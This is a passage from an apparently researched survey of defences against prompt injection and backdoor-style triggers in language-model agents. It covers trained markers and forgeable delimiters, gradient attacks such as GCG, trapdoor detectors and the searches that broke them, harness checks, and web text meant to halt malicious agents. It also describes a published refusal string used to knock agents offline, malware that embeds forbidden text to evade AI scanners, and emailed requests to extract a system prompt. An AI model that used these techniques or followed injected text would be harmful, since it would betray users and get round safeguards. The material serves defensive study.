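Both teams tested their models on 208 single-turn tasks without tools, with an injected command to print a fixed phrase. Against an undefended Llama-7B, an attack that copied the real delimiters and added a fake answer worked 96% of the time. StruQ cut this to 0%, and no handwritten attack in the main test succeeded more than 2% of the time. StruQ hardly changed how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. The rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% on Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% on Mistral.

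Automated attacks were much harder to stop. Injections that a second language model repeatedly rewrote succeeded 9% of the time against StruQ on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. GCG needs access to the model's weights, so it is a realistic threat to open models and more of a worst case for closed ones.

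In its own paper, SecAlign resisted attacks better than StruQ. The strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded against SecAlign 8% of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 45% and 27% against StruQ. SecAlign also preserved the quality of the original models' answers.

For agents, the relevant results come from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which revised the training recipe after the original badly impaired a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on tool-using tasks. With the new recipe, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the model completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 59.8%. The improvement on ordinary tasks was specific to that model, and Chen and colleagues don't know its cause. On InjecAgent, attack success fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time on the single-question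 test, and Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved".

The AgentDojo result is the best evidence in this group that a model can learn to use a marker while it works as an agent. But the test used attacks written in advance, and the marker is public.

### DefensiveTokens

StruQ and SecAlign change the model for everyone who uses it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a defence that each developer could switch on or off. Their method, described in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

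A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else. The provider adds five new tokens and trains only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in total, to minimise

− log p(y | [t; x])

where t stands for the five embeddings, placed in front of the input x. The target y is the answer the unprotected model gives when there is no injection. The training examples follow StruQ's recipe. A developer who wants protection puts the five tokens at the front of each request, and one who leaves them out gets exactly the original model. Position matters: when Chen and colleagues trained the tokens for the end of the input instead, the model's win rate on a quality test fell to 5.1%, compared with 28.5% for tokens at the start.

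In use, this is very close to the safe mode for fine-tuning services, since a fixed prefix changes how the model treats everything after it. But Chen and colleagues tested it on injected instructions. On TaskTracker, a set of 31,000 cases with an injection in a passage of text, the average attack success rate across four models was 0.24% with the defence. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 16.4% to 37.2%. Win rates on the main quality test changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, some up and some down.

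They also compared the tokens with versions of StruQ and SecAlign on harder tests. The table gives attack success rates for GCG on single questions and for handwritten attacks on InjecAgent.

| Model and test | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, all weights trained | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GCG | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama3-8B, InjecAgent | 29.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
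| Llama3.1-8B, GCG | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, InjecAgent | 33.0% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Falcon3-7B, GCG | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Falcon3-7B, InjecAgent | 20.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InjecAgent | 23.5% | 15.8% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

SecAlign is nearly immune to GCG on the Llama models, but not on Falcon and Qwen. StruQ's result on Llama3-8B is also much better than the 45% in the SecAlign paper. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 45% is for the strongest of three optimised attacks and the later version of StruQ was trained on the model's own answers. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the details of training matter about as much as the choice of method.

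DefensiveTokens did well on InjecAgent with three of the four models, but on Qwen they stopped only about a third of the attacks that had worked without them. A developer can't assume the switch works on a new model without testing it. InjecAgent measures only whether the model makes the harmful call, so these results don't show whether the protected agent would have finished the user's task.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, combined trained embeddings with StruQ's idea of marking boundaries. They trained four tokens to mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data, and left the model unchanged. On Llama 3.1 8B, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time with the tokens at the boundaries, and 23.08% with the same number of tokens at the front. That gap may overstate the benefit of marking boundaries, because the version with tokens at the front may have been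 a weak comparison. DefensiveTokens, which also go at the front, had an attack success rate of 0.48% on the same model and benchmark. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method on agents.

### Who can write the marker?

The researchers who tested StruQ, SecAlign and DefensiveTokens assumed that the attacker knows the markers. These defences depend instead on the attacker being unable to place the markers in the model's input. StruQ's front end removes them from the data, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes the same kind of filter in SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign likewise assumes that untrusted text can't break out of its assigned role, which is true if the developer uses well-written software.

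In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 widely downloaded open chat models to see how their tokenizers, which turn text into tokens, handle reserved markers. In every model, a user could produce a real marker by typing its written form. A setting that developers often recommend as a fix left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable. The markers it misses are mostly those around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on.

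Yang and colleagues propose giving the reserved tokens no written form and having the harness insert them directly as numbers. This guarantees that text can't produce a reserved token, and it doesn't require deleting anything from the user's documents. The guarantee holds only for text that passes through the tokenizer, however, and it doesn't ensure that the model treats a real marker differently from an imitation.

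In tests on five models whose system message only described the task, an injected instruction with forged markers that opened a new user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time. The instruction still succeeded 92.8% of the time when the same markers reached the model as plain text, and about as often when the markers were misspelled. The models were responding mostly to text that looked like a boundary, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues described.

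The real markers mattered more when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. Plain injections then succeeded 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Ministral-3-8B, but injections with forged markers succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Removing the real markers cut the success rates of forged markers to 50.0% and 23.3%. On Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

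A secure system needs both software that makes a marker impossible to forge and training that teaches the model to ignore imitations. In the StruQ tests, attacks using delimiters that nearly matched the real ones succeeded up to 96% of the time against an undefended model and at most 1% of the time after training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who fully knew the four LTBD markers, and forged versions succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. But they had trained the model on the same five kinds of forgery, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle a kind it hasn't seen.

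### Are these backdoors?

The fine-tuned version of Signed-Prompt best fits the definition of a backdoor, because its trigger is rare and secret and the model learned to issue a working command only when the trigger was present. It is also the version with the least evidence. FATH isn't a backdoor, because it involves no training and its tags change each time.

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to depend on a marker, which is the central feature of a backdoor. Chen and colleagues create this dependence much as an attacker would, by altering some of the training examples. But the markers appear in every properly formatted request, so the behaviour isn't hidden during ordinary use. The behaviour also depends on where a sentence appears. The model should answer a question about dinosaurs in the instruction part but treat the same question as text in the data part. A simple rule with one branch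 for "trigger present" and another for "trigger absent" doesn't capture this dependence on position.

A model behaves one way with DefensiveTokens and another way without them, much like a model with a backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger can be an arbitrary word because training has stored the special behaviour in the model's weights. DefensiveTokens leave the weights unchanged, so the behaviour comes from the tokens themselves. Their trained embeddings are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so no ordinary word would have the same effect.

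How each design fails probably matters more than what it is called. A public marker seems preferable to a secret signature, because a developer can test before release whether the software lets someone forge the marker, as Yang and colleagues did, whereas a signature can leak without its owner finding out. But relying on training brings back one of the risks of ordinary backdoors, because an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data can plant a trigger that defeats StruQ and SecAlign.

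### If the harness knows the source, why ask the model?

All of these methods turn information the harness already has, the source of each piece of text, into a signal for the model, and they depend on the model acting on it. The harness could instead withhold that information from the model and use it to check what the model tries to do. The forwarding call would then fail even if the model followed the injected instruction.

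Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, built a system of this kind. Before deployment, they list every tool that can change something or send data out, and the parameters that could cause harm, such as the recipient of an email. Each of these parameters has a default rule for where its value may come from. When a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and trusted account details, but nothing an attacker could have written, and adjusts the rules to the task. As the agent works, ordinary code records the source of each piece of text, using evidence such as an email's verified sender. Before any risky call, the code checks that each guarded value appears in an approved source.

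In the inbox example, the user asked for a summary and named nobody to send files to. The outside address appears only in a stranger's email. If the rule for recipients requires an address from the user's request, the code blocks the call however the email is worded. If the user had asked for a reply to a named colleague, the colleague's verified messages would count as an approved source, and the reply could go ahead.

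On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended agent tasks and 560 attack cases, ROPE reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. The rate was 0.2–0.3% on all four models tested. An adaptive attack that kept rewriting its injections against the running defence barely changed the rate. ROPE also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed without an attack from 46.7% to 36.7%. With the best competing defence that had a low attack success rate, the share was 18.3%.

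Ma and colleagues also proved that if a parameter's rule requires an approved source, a value that occurs only in text an attacker could have written will never reach that parameter. No one has proved this for a trained marker. The proof assumes that the platform identifies sources correctly, that the user's own records stay clean, and that the list of risky tools and parameters is complete. A mistake in any of these could leave a gap, but a developer can at least check for one.

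The guarantee covers where a value came from, not whether the action makes sense. An injection might still cause the agent to send the wrong file to someone the user had named. The proof doesn't apply to parameters that have to stay open, such as the wording of an email the agent writes. The code may also reject a correct value that the agent worked out, because the value appears nowhere in the approved text.

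Checks on tool parameters are harder to write for a coding agent, because a single shell command can do almost anything. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that puts its checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Whatever the agent runs on the computer must go through the kernel to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. Argus records what the user asked for and compares these operations with it. If one doesn't fit, Argus stops the process responsible and tells the agent, which can try another way of completing the task.

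The tests of Argus used agents running real shell commands, in 126 runs with attacks and 43 without. Across four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1, the defence success rate ranged from 61.1% to 100%. The mean blocking rate was 74.1%, and the agents kept 96.8–98.4% of their utility. Argus runs outside the agent's own processes, so an injected instruction can't easily switch it off. But it still has to judge whether a low-level operation fits a request in ordinary language, and it often gets this wrong. It would probably help less with the email assistant, because if the mail service runs on another company's computers, forwarding a file appears in the local kernel only as a network connection.

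Enforcement outside the model gives the stronger guarantee for actions that the software can describe in advance, but this does not make training pointless. Ma and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply, because these involve no tool call. If the stranger's email makes the assistant leave an important message out of the summary, ROPE has no tool call to check, but a model that had learned to treat the email as data might still write the summary correctly. Such a model would also be less likely to attempt a forbidden call, and so more likely to finish the user's task without being blocked.

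The harness also can't always determine from an instruction's source whether the agent should obey it, since a user may ask the agent to do what an email says. Ma and colleagues found these requests difficult for every defence they tested, and all four models failed the same three of the eight such tasks in AgentDyn. A trained marker doesn't solve this problem. Meta-SecAlign, for example, needs the system to specify clearly which input to trust, and offers no protection when the agent has to decide.

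## Can a planted trap reveal or stop an attacker?

To set a trap, the owner plants something that only an attacker should touch and watches for contact with it. The model doesn't have to work out who wrote an instruction. Traps trained into a model's weights have caught many attackers who didn't know about them, but often failed once an attacker looked for a way around them. Traps among an agent's tools are easier to build, but in their main test an ordinary list of approved values raised most of the alarms.

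### A trapdoor in an image classifier

To protect one label, y_t, Shan and colleagues make a faint pattern Δ, such as five small squares of random noise blended into an image at a tenth of full strength. They add Δ to training images of other things and label them all y_t. With F for the classifier and ℓ for its loss, training minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on an ordinary image x with true label y. The second makes it output y_t whenever the pattern is present.

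The owner then records what the pattern does inside the network. Let g(x) be the activations in the layer just before the output. The trapdoor's signature S is the average of g(x + Δ) over many images, and the detector flags an incoming image if

cos(g(x), S) > φ

The cosine is close to 1 when two activation patterns have nearly the same proportions, regardless of their overall size. The owner sets the threshold φ so that the detector flags an acceptable share of clean images, such as 5%.

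An attacker who wants the answer y_t searches for a small change ε that makes ℓ(y_t, F(x + ε)) as low as possible. Training has already made this loss low at ε = Δ for almost any starting image. The trapdoor is therefore a wide dip in the loss surface, and an attack program that always moves toward lower loss is likely to end up in it.

Shan and colleagues tested six standard attacks on four image tasks, using models with a trapdoor for every label. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught at least 94% of the attacks in every combination of attack and task, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04%. An attacker with a clean copy of the model gained little, because at most 3% of the attacks built on that copy worked on the trapdoored model.

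They also proved that an image whose activations closely resemble the trapdoor's will very probably fool the classifier. They acknowledged that they had not proved the converse, that every image that fools the classifier resembles the trapdoor.

### Carlini's attack

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, exploited that gap before the paper appeared at its conference. His attack, described in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020), searches for an image that fools the classifier while staying unlike the signature. If the current image doesn't yet fool the classifier, the program takes a step towards the wrong answer, after removing the part of the step that would make the image easier to detect. If the image does fool the classifier, the program takes a step away from the signature.

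When set to flag 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of these attacks. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean image, fell to 0.02, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attacks changed the images no more than the defence had allowed for. Carlini needed two and a half hours from first looking at the code.

Keeping the signature secret didn't protect the defence. An attacker can get a good estimate of the signature by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations, because ordinary attacks fall into the trap. A trapdoor that works better against naive attackers is therefore easier for a careful one to locate.

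Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini and reported in their own paper that both attacks "effectively break" the basic version. They then changed the detector to compare only a random 5% of the neurons, and the owner can keep changing which ones. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. They called the results preliminary, and the defence would still need a lot of work.

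The amended version, with random neurons, was broken in less than a year. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), which Carlini co-wrote, attacked it with a refined two-goal search. On small colour photographs, with the detector set at 5% false alarms, every attack succeeded, compared with the 2% originally reported for the defence. The attacker had full access to the detector, which Shan and colleagues had assumed the owner could keep secure. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded it.

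The defence wrongly assumed that attackers would search only for an input that fools the model. A trapdoor adds an easy weakness but doesn't remove the natural ones, and an attacker can still find them by searching for inputs that both fool the model and don't resemble the trap.

### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) applies the idea to programs that classify text, for example by sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The defence targets universal triggers, which are short phrases that an attacker can add to any text to force a chosen label. A two-token phrase cut one classifier's accuracy on the attacked class of reviews to below 2%.

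DARCY picks trapdoor words for each label, adds them to examples from the other classes and trains the classifier to give those examples that label. A separate small network then learns to recognise the words' effect on the classifier's last layer. DARCY uses this network instead of a simpler search for the words themselves because the attacker's program may find a neighbouring word that has the same effect.

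DARCY detected up to 99% of attacks by attackers who knew nothing of the trap, with a false alarm rate below 2% in most cases. Le and colleagues also tested better-informed attackers. An attacker who built a replica of the detector could cut detection to almost zero when each label had a single trapdoor, but detection recovered to above 98% with ten or more trapdoors per label. An attacker with access to the real detector greatly weakened the defence, regardless of the number of trapdoors.

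Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, built a stronger attack that uses the detector. It keeps only phrases that produce nearly the same detector output as harmless text, then picks the most damaging ones. With five trapdoors per label, detection fell by at least 40.8 percentage points on recurrent networks and 90.6 points on convolutional networks, two older designs for processing text. For a convolutional network reading film reviews, detection fell from 99.5% to 1.7%. Planting more trapdoors is not an easy fix, because 50 of them reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by about 35%.

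The defence fails as it does with images, because the defender checks for one kind of internal pattern and the attacker searches for an input that works without producing it.

### Trap tokens in a chat model

The closest version for modern language models is Snare, which defends chat models against jailbreak suffixes, strings that a program optimises and adds to a harmful question. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, choose 100 tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that the attacker's program is drawn to them. Let S be a suffix, and S′ the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token. Two of the training terms are

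max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ)

max(0, η − L(S′))

L is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin the harmful answer. The first term pushes the loss for S′ below the loss for S by a margin γ, so the trap token seems to help the attack. The second keeps the loss for S′ above a floor η, so that the token does not lead to a jailbreak. If a jailbreak succeeds anyway, software counts the trap tokens in the prompt and flags the prompt if there are too many.

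Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average without a defence and 8.3% of the time with Snare. With Snare, only 1% both succeeded and went untraced. Most of the benefit therefore came from attacks failing rather than from tracing.

The tracing result also depends heavily on one attack method. Software traced 109 of the 124 successful jailbreaks (87.9%), including all 91 that came from that method. It traced 18 of the 33 that came from the other four methods.

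An attacker who knew all 100 trap tokens and avoided them almost eliminated the trace, but the attack still never succeeded. Snare resisted this kind of attacker better than the earlier trapdoors did, but Du and colleagues tested this with only one attack on one model, and that attack had worked only 28% of the time on the undefended model. They limit the tracing to optimised suffixes because a handwritten jailbreak need not contain any trap tokens.

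In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train chat models so that a jailbreak that gets past their refusals tends to produce a decoy answer, which looks harmful to an automated judge but is useless in practice. The training also lowered the average jailbreak success rate in most of their settings. The decoys waste the attacker's time but don't alert the owner to the attack.

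### Fake tools and planted credentials

An agent's owner can set traps without touching the weights. AgentShield, by Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, adds three layers to the harness:

- three fake tools, or decoys, with plainly malicious names
- five fake credentials, such as a password and an API key, which set off an alarm if they appear in any outgoing call
- a list of approved values for sensitive parameters, such as bank accounts and email domains

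The software checks each call before the tool runs. It never reads the injected text, so it detects attacks in Kurdish or Arabic nearly as well as attacks in English. The owner can also change a fake tool in minutes, while a new trapdoor requires more training.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on AgentDojo with four models. The left half of the table comes from 512 ordinary attacks per model. The right half comes from an adaptive study of 1,728 runs across the four models, whose attacks assumed an attacker who knew there was some defence, knew the names of the fake tools, or knew all three layers.

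| Model | Attempts flagged | Fake-tool alarms | Approved-list alarms | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | 24 | 2 |

The share of attempts flagged looks low because the models ignored most of the injections, which left nothing to detect. Rassul and Rashid report that, among ordinary attacks the agent did follow, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper also gives undefended attack success rates of 10% and 0% for the same models, or about 51 successes and none. The two counts must be based on different definitions of success.

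The approved list raised far more alarms than the fake tools on every model, and the planted credentials caught nothing in the standard tests, where agents had no reason to browse files. The list checks tool parameters, like a simpler ROPE without source tracking, so it isn't a trap. In the inbox example, the list would stop the forwarding call that the fake tools miss, unless the outside address was on it. If the email told the agent to send the files to an approved contact, all three layers would miss the attack.

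The adaptive study had 1,728 runs, but only 84 of the attacks succeeded, so it tested detection on a small sample. AgentShield caught 77 of the 84. That includes all 43 on commercial models, but these were all on GPT-4o-mini, and a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The seven misses came from two gaps in the parameter checks. Llama put spaces in a bank account number, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield didn't monitor. Both gaps are easy to fix, but an attacker would look for others.

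Some of the adaptive attacks were also not very evasive. Rassul and Rashid report that agents called the fake tools 87 times even after attackers warned them not to, and conclude that such warnings don't reliably work. But 87 is the total for the whole adaptive study, and one of its sample attacks orders the agent to run a fake tool by name. People wrote all the attacks by hand. The study included none from a program that kept searching until it got past the checks, the method that broke the trapdoors in image classifiers.

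There were no false alarms in 485 runs without attacks, all on GPT-4o-mini. These runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than 485 different tasks would be. The fake tools should rarely cause false alarms, but the approved list probably would in a real office, for example when a user first writes to a new accountant.

Rassul and Rashid also trained a classifier to recognise hijacked agents by their patterns of tool use, using calls to the fake tools as labels. The classifier carried over well from the two GPT models to Llama and DeepSeek. But they tested it only on compromises that had triggered a trap, and an owner most needs help finding the ones that didn't.

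### Text that tells a malicious agent to stop

Sometimes the agent is the attacker, for example when its operator sends it to collect personal data from a website. The site's owner can't retrain the agent or inspect its tool calls, but can choose the text it reads there. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built KillBench to test whether text on a page can make such an agent stop. The site's owner uses prompt injection as the defence, without planting a trigger in the model.

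In the version revised in 2026, KillBench has 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, such as harassment, cybercrime and scanning a site for weaknesses. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3, and met the text on the second page they visited. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text. AutoGuard, their own method, uses one language model to propose stopping texts and tests them on several others. To avoid crediting the text with refusals that would have happened anyway, they calculate

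halt rate = share that stopped on reading the text / (1 − share that refused before reaching it)

If 40 of 100 agents refused at the start and 30 of the remaining 60 stopped at the text, the halt rate would be 50%.

| Text on the page | Mean halt rate, malicious agents | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Handwritten injected command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
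| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Suffix optimised with GCG | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The highest stop rate was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images. But the average across all four texts was 46.2% on GPT-5.2 and only 8.9% on Gemma4, and whoever runs a malicious agent can choose the model. The legal warning stopped a model with its safety training removed only 0.16% of the time, while AutoGuard stopped it 39.47% of the time. Removing the training that makes a model refuse its user's requests evidently doesn't stop it from following text on web pages.

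Every text also disrupted harmless agents, as the last column shows, and this is the more serious problem for a site that wants legitimate visitors. The two texts that gave a plain order or warning stopped nearly all harmless agents from finishing their tasks. AutoGuard did better, perhaps because its text is meant to convince the model that its task is illegitimate, but it still prevented almost three quarters of the legitimate work. A stop signal that the developer builds into the model, such as the public string that stopped Claude, would also stop harmless agents, since it doesn't depend on what the agent is doing.

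These traps work only if the agent follows instructions in outside text. Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that got that far received the text, so their rates are upper bounds for real sites, where an agent might skip the page or cut the text before the model sees it. The operator can also tell the agent to ignore such messages. When the system prompt did this, the share of Grok-4.3 agents that AutoGuard stopped fell from 71.27% to 31.07%.

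A malicious operator could also use the defences meant for honest agents. A model trained with SecAlign to treat web pages as data should ignore a site's order to stop, like any other injected instruction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a kill switch would have to work against such defences, but they did not test whether one does. If training against prompt injection keeps improving, this way of stopping malicious agents will probably become less effective.

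## What happens when someone else learns the trigger?

People who design a safe mode or an instruction key assume that outsiders don't know the trigger. One public case shows what people do once they know a trigger, although that trigger was probably not a backdoor.

### The Claude refusal string

Anthropic's Claude models can stream an answer, sending it piece by piece as they generate it. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check the stream for policy violations and can cut it off with a refusal. Anthropic published a special string in its documentation that produced a refusal when sent as a prompt, so that developers could test how their software handled one. Anthropic also told developers to remove the refused turn from the conversation, because Claude would keep refusing as long as that turn stayed there.

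On 13 February, the blogger cerement (2026) wrote in *of agents and refusals* that the string had circulated online a couple of days earlier. Some site owners used it to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger fed up with spam from language models, added it to every page of a personal site. Claude then stopped the chat when Aphyr asked about a page, but only if the string had a particular format.

Other people used the string against agents. In one case, somebody posted it on the Wikipedia talk page of an agent that runs on Claude, and every time the agent's scheduled task fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. The agent's own account, clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack*, describes twelve hours of debugging. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent had misbehaved. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, apparently because the string was still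 in the saved context. The problem was eventually fixed by clearing the context and having the harness replace the string in anything it fetched.

In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette lists other ways the trigger string can reach a model, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and shared chats, and points to malware that used the technique. An automated reviewer is an attractive target because a document containing the string may stop the model before it chooses a tool, so none of the checks run. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik warns that the record of such a stop can look like a normal completion. The software should mark the review as incomplete instead of accepting the result.

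Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer works. But attackers did not need that exact string. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes malware that opens with a block of text on forbidden topics. The computer skips the block when it runs the program, but a language model that scans the file may refuse to continue. According to JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, this can work even when the model can analyse the file, because a separate guardrail cuts off the answer. A scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" then lets the malware through. Ordinary scanning rules that don't involve a language model still work.

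The refusal string shows the risk of a public trigger, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor in Claude's weights. Anthropic's documentation, including the later version, *Handle streaming refusals*, attributes these refusals to classifiers and lists them separately from refusals that the model itself generates. Software outside the model could produce the same effect by checking for the exact string.

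### A stolen stop trigger and a stolen key

Suppose the email assistant has a stop trigger and the stranger knows it. The stranger puts the trigger in an email, so the assistant halts as soon as it reads the inbox, and the user gets no summary. If the harness keeps that email in the conversation history, later requests fail too, until someone finds and removes it. This could be expensive for a business that relies on the assistant, but the private files aren't leaked.

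If the stranger knows the assistant's instruction key, the email can contain a signed instruction to forward the files. The model has learned to treat signed instructions as the user's, so it requests a tool call to forward the files, and a harness without further checks runs it. The assistant can then write the summary as usual, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

If an attacker steals the key, the user might be worse off than with no defence. A model trained on the key should obey nearly every injected instruction signed with it, whereas an undefended model ignores many injected instructions.

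Stopping the agent can still cause serious harm when its job is to guard something. If the assistant screens incoming mail for fraud, a scammer can include the stop trigger in an email to prevent the check. The scam could then reach the user unless the harness holds any email whose check did not finish.

The secret prompt in Wang and colleagues' safe mode would do little harm if it appeared in a stranger's email. But the method was built for fine-tuning services, where a customer who learned the prompt could put it in front of harmful examples in the uploaded file. Training would then teach the model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt was present, the opposite of what the provider wanted.

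Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats the trigger and the planted behaviour as separate objects. Someone who didn't plant the behaviour may find the trigger long afterwards and use it. Matsuoka also points out that the harness limits the damage, since an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whoever tells it to. The same applies to a stolen key. If the harness removes the forwarding tool while the assistant reads strangers' mail, the assistant can't carry out a signed instruction to forward mail. ROPE's check on the source of the recipient's address would also block the forwarding call.

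### Could an attacker guess it?

Wang and colleagues used 150 random tokens as their secret. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible secrets is

32,000^150 = 10^(150 × log₁₀ 32,000) ≈ 10^(150 × 4.505) ≈ 10^676

A program that tried a trillion secrets a second for a billion years would test about 3 × 10^28 of them. Nobody is going to guess the exact string, so leaks are a much bigger concern for an owner.

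But this figure counts only exact matches. A model learns to recognise its trigger from examples, so it may respond to something close, whereas password software rejects an entry with one wrong character. The difficulty of guessing therefore depends on the smallest piece of the trigger that works.

Suppose any three consecutive tokens from the 150-token secret were enough to activate the backdoor. The secret contains 148 such sequences, and there are about 3.3 × 10^13 possible three-token strings, so roughly one guess in 220 billion would succeed. If any single token were enough, about one random token in 213 would work, and the secret's length would give almost no protection.

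#### Evidence on near matches

The most direct test is in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of backdoors that attackers plant. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a five-token trigger appeared, then tried random selections of the five tokens. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an owner can't predict how much of a trigger will set off the backdoor without testing it.

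If a trigger is a meaningful word, related words can also activate the backdoor. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), one of the few tests outside chat, studied agents that control robots and used ordinary adverbs as triggers for a small vehicle. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with a trained word, 83% with words that resembled it, and over 75% with unseen words of similar meaning.

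Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found that a wider range of triggers could activate a backdoor in a chat model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several names for a particular US politician. The names of other prominent politicians then had the same effect up to 97% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that unrelated words can also activate a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that were not part of the training trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *Patronus* (2025) describes searches that found triggers nobody had meant to plant, possibly because training several triggers together had created combinations with similar internal effects. An owner who wants both a safe mode and an access key in one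 model should therefore look for accidental triggers as well as test the intended ones.

None of these tests used a secret of 150 random tokens. Random tokens have no related words that might also set off the backdoor, which is an advantage. But training may not make the model depend on all 150 if a few are enough to tell the provider's examples from the customer's. Wang and colleagues' secret could be as hard to guess as calculated above, weak enough for an attacker to find by trial and error, or anywhere in between.

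A harness that has the key can search each incoming email for it and remove any copy, and finding one would also alert the owner to a leak. But an exact search will miss fragments and variants of the key, which the model might still respond to.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers could use extra training to make a trigger more precise. An owner could do the same by adding phrases that almost match the trigger to the training data, paired with the model's ordinary behaviour. That wouldn't protect the model if the exact trigger leaked.

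### How a trigger leaks

A trigger in the system prompt is part of the text the model reads on every request, so the model may repeat it. A user could ask for the instructions at the top of the conversation, perhaps in a disguised form such as a translation. The stranger in the inbox example could email the assistant and ask it to include its instructions in a reply. This email would look fairly harmless because it doesn't ask for private files. If it worked, the stranger could include the trigger in a second email.

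Copies of the prompt may also exist in logs, saved conversations and the harness's own code. Trend Micro reports that in late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code for its coding agent, Claude Code, in a software package it released. Any key written into that code would have been released too.

Some people have to know the trigger. Engineers who prepare the training data can see it, and so can anyone who writes the prompt or has access to the logs. An insider can use the trigger without breaking into anything, and may still know it after leaving the company.

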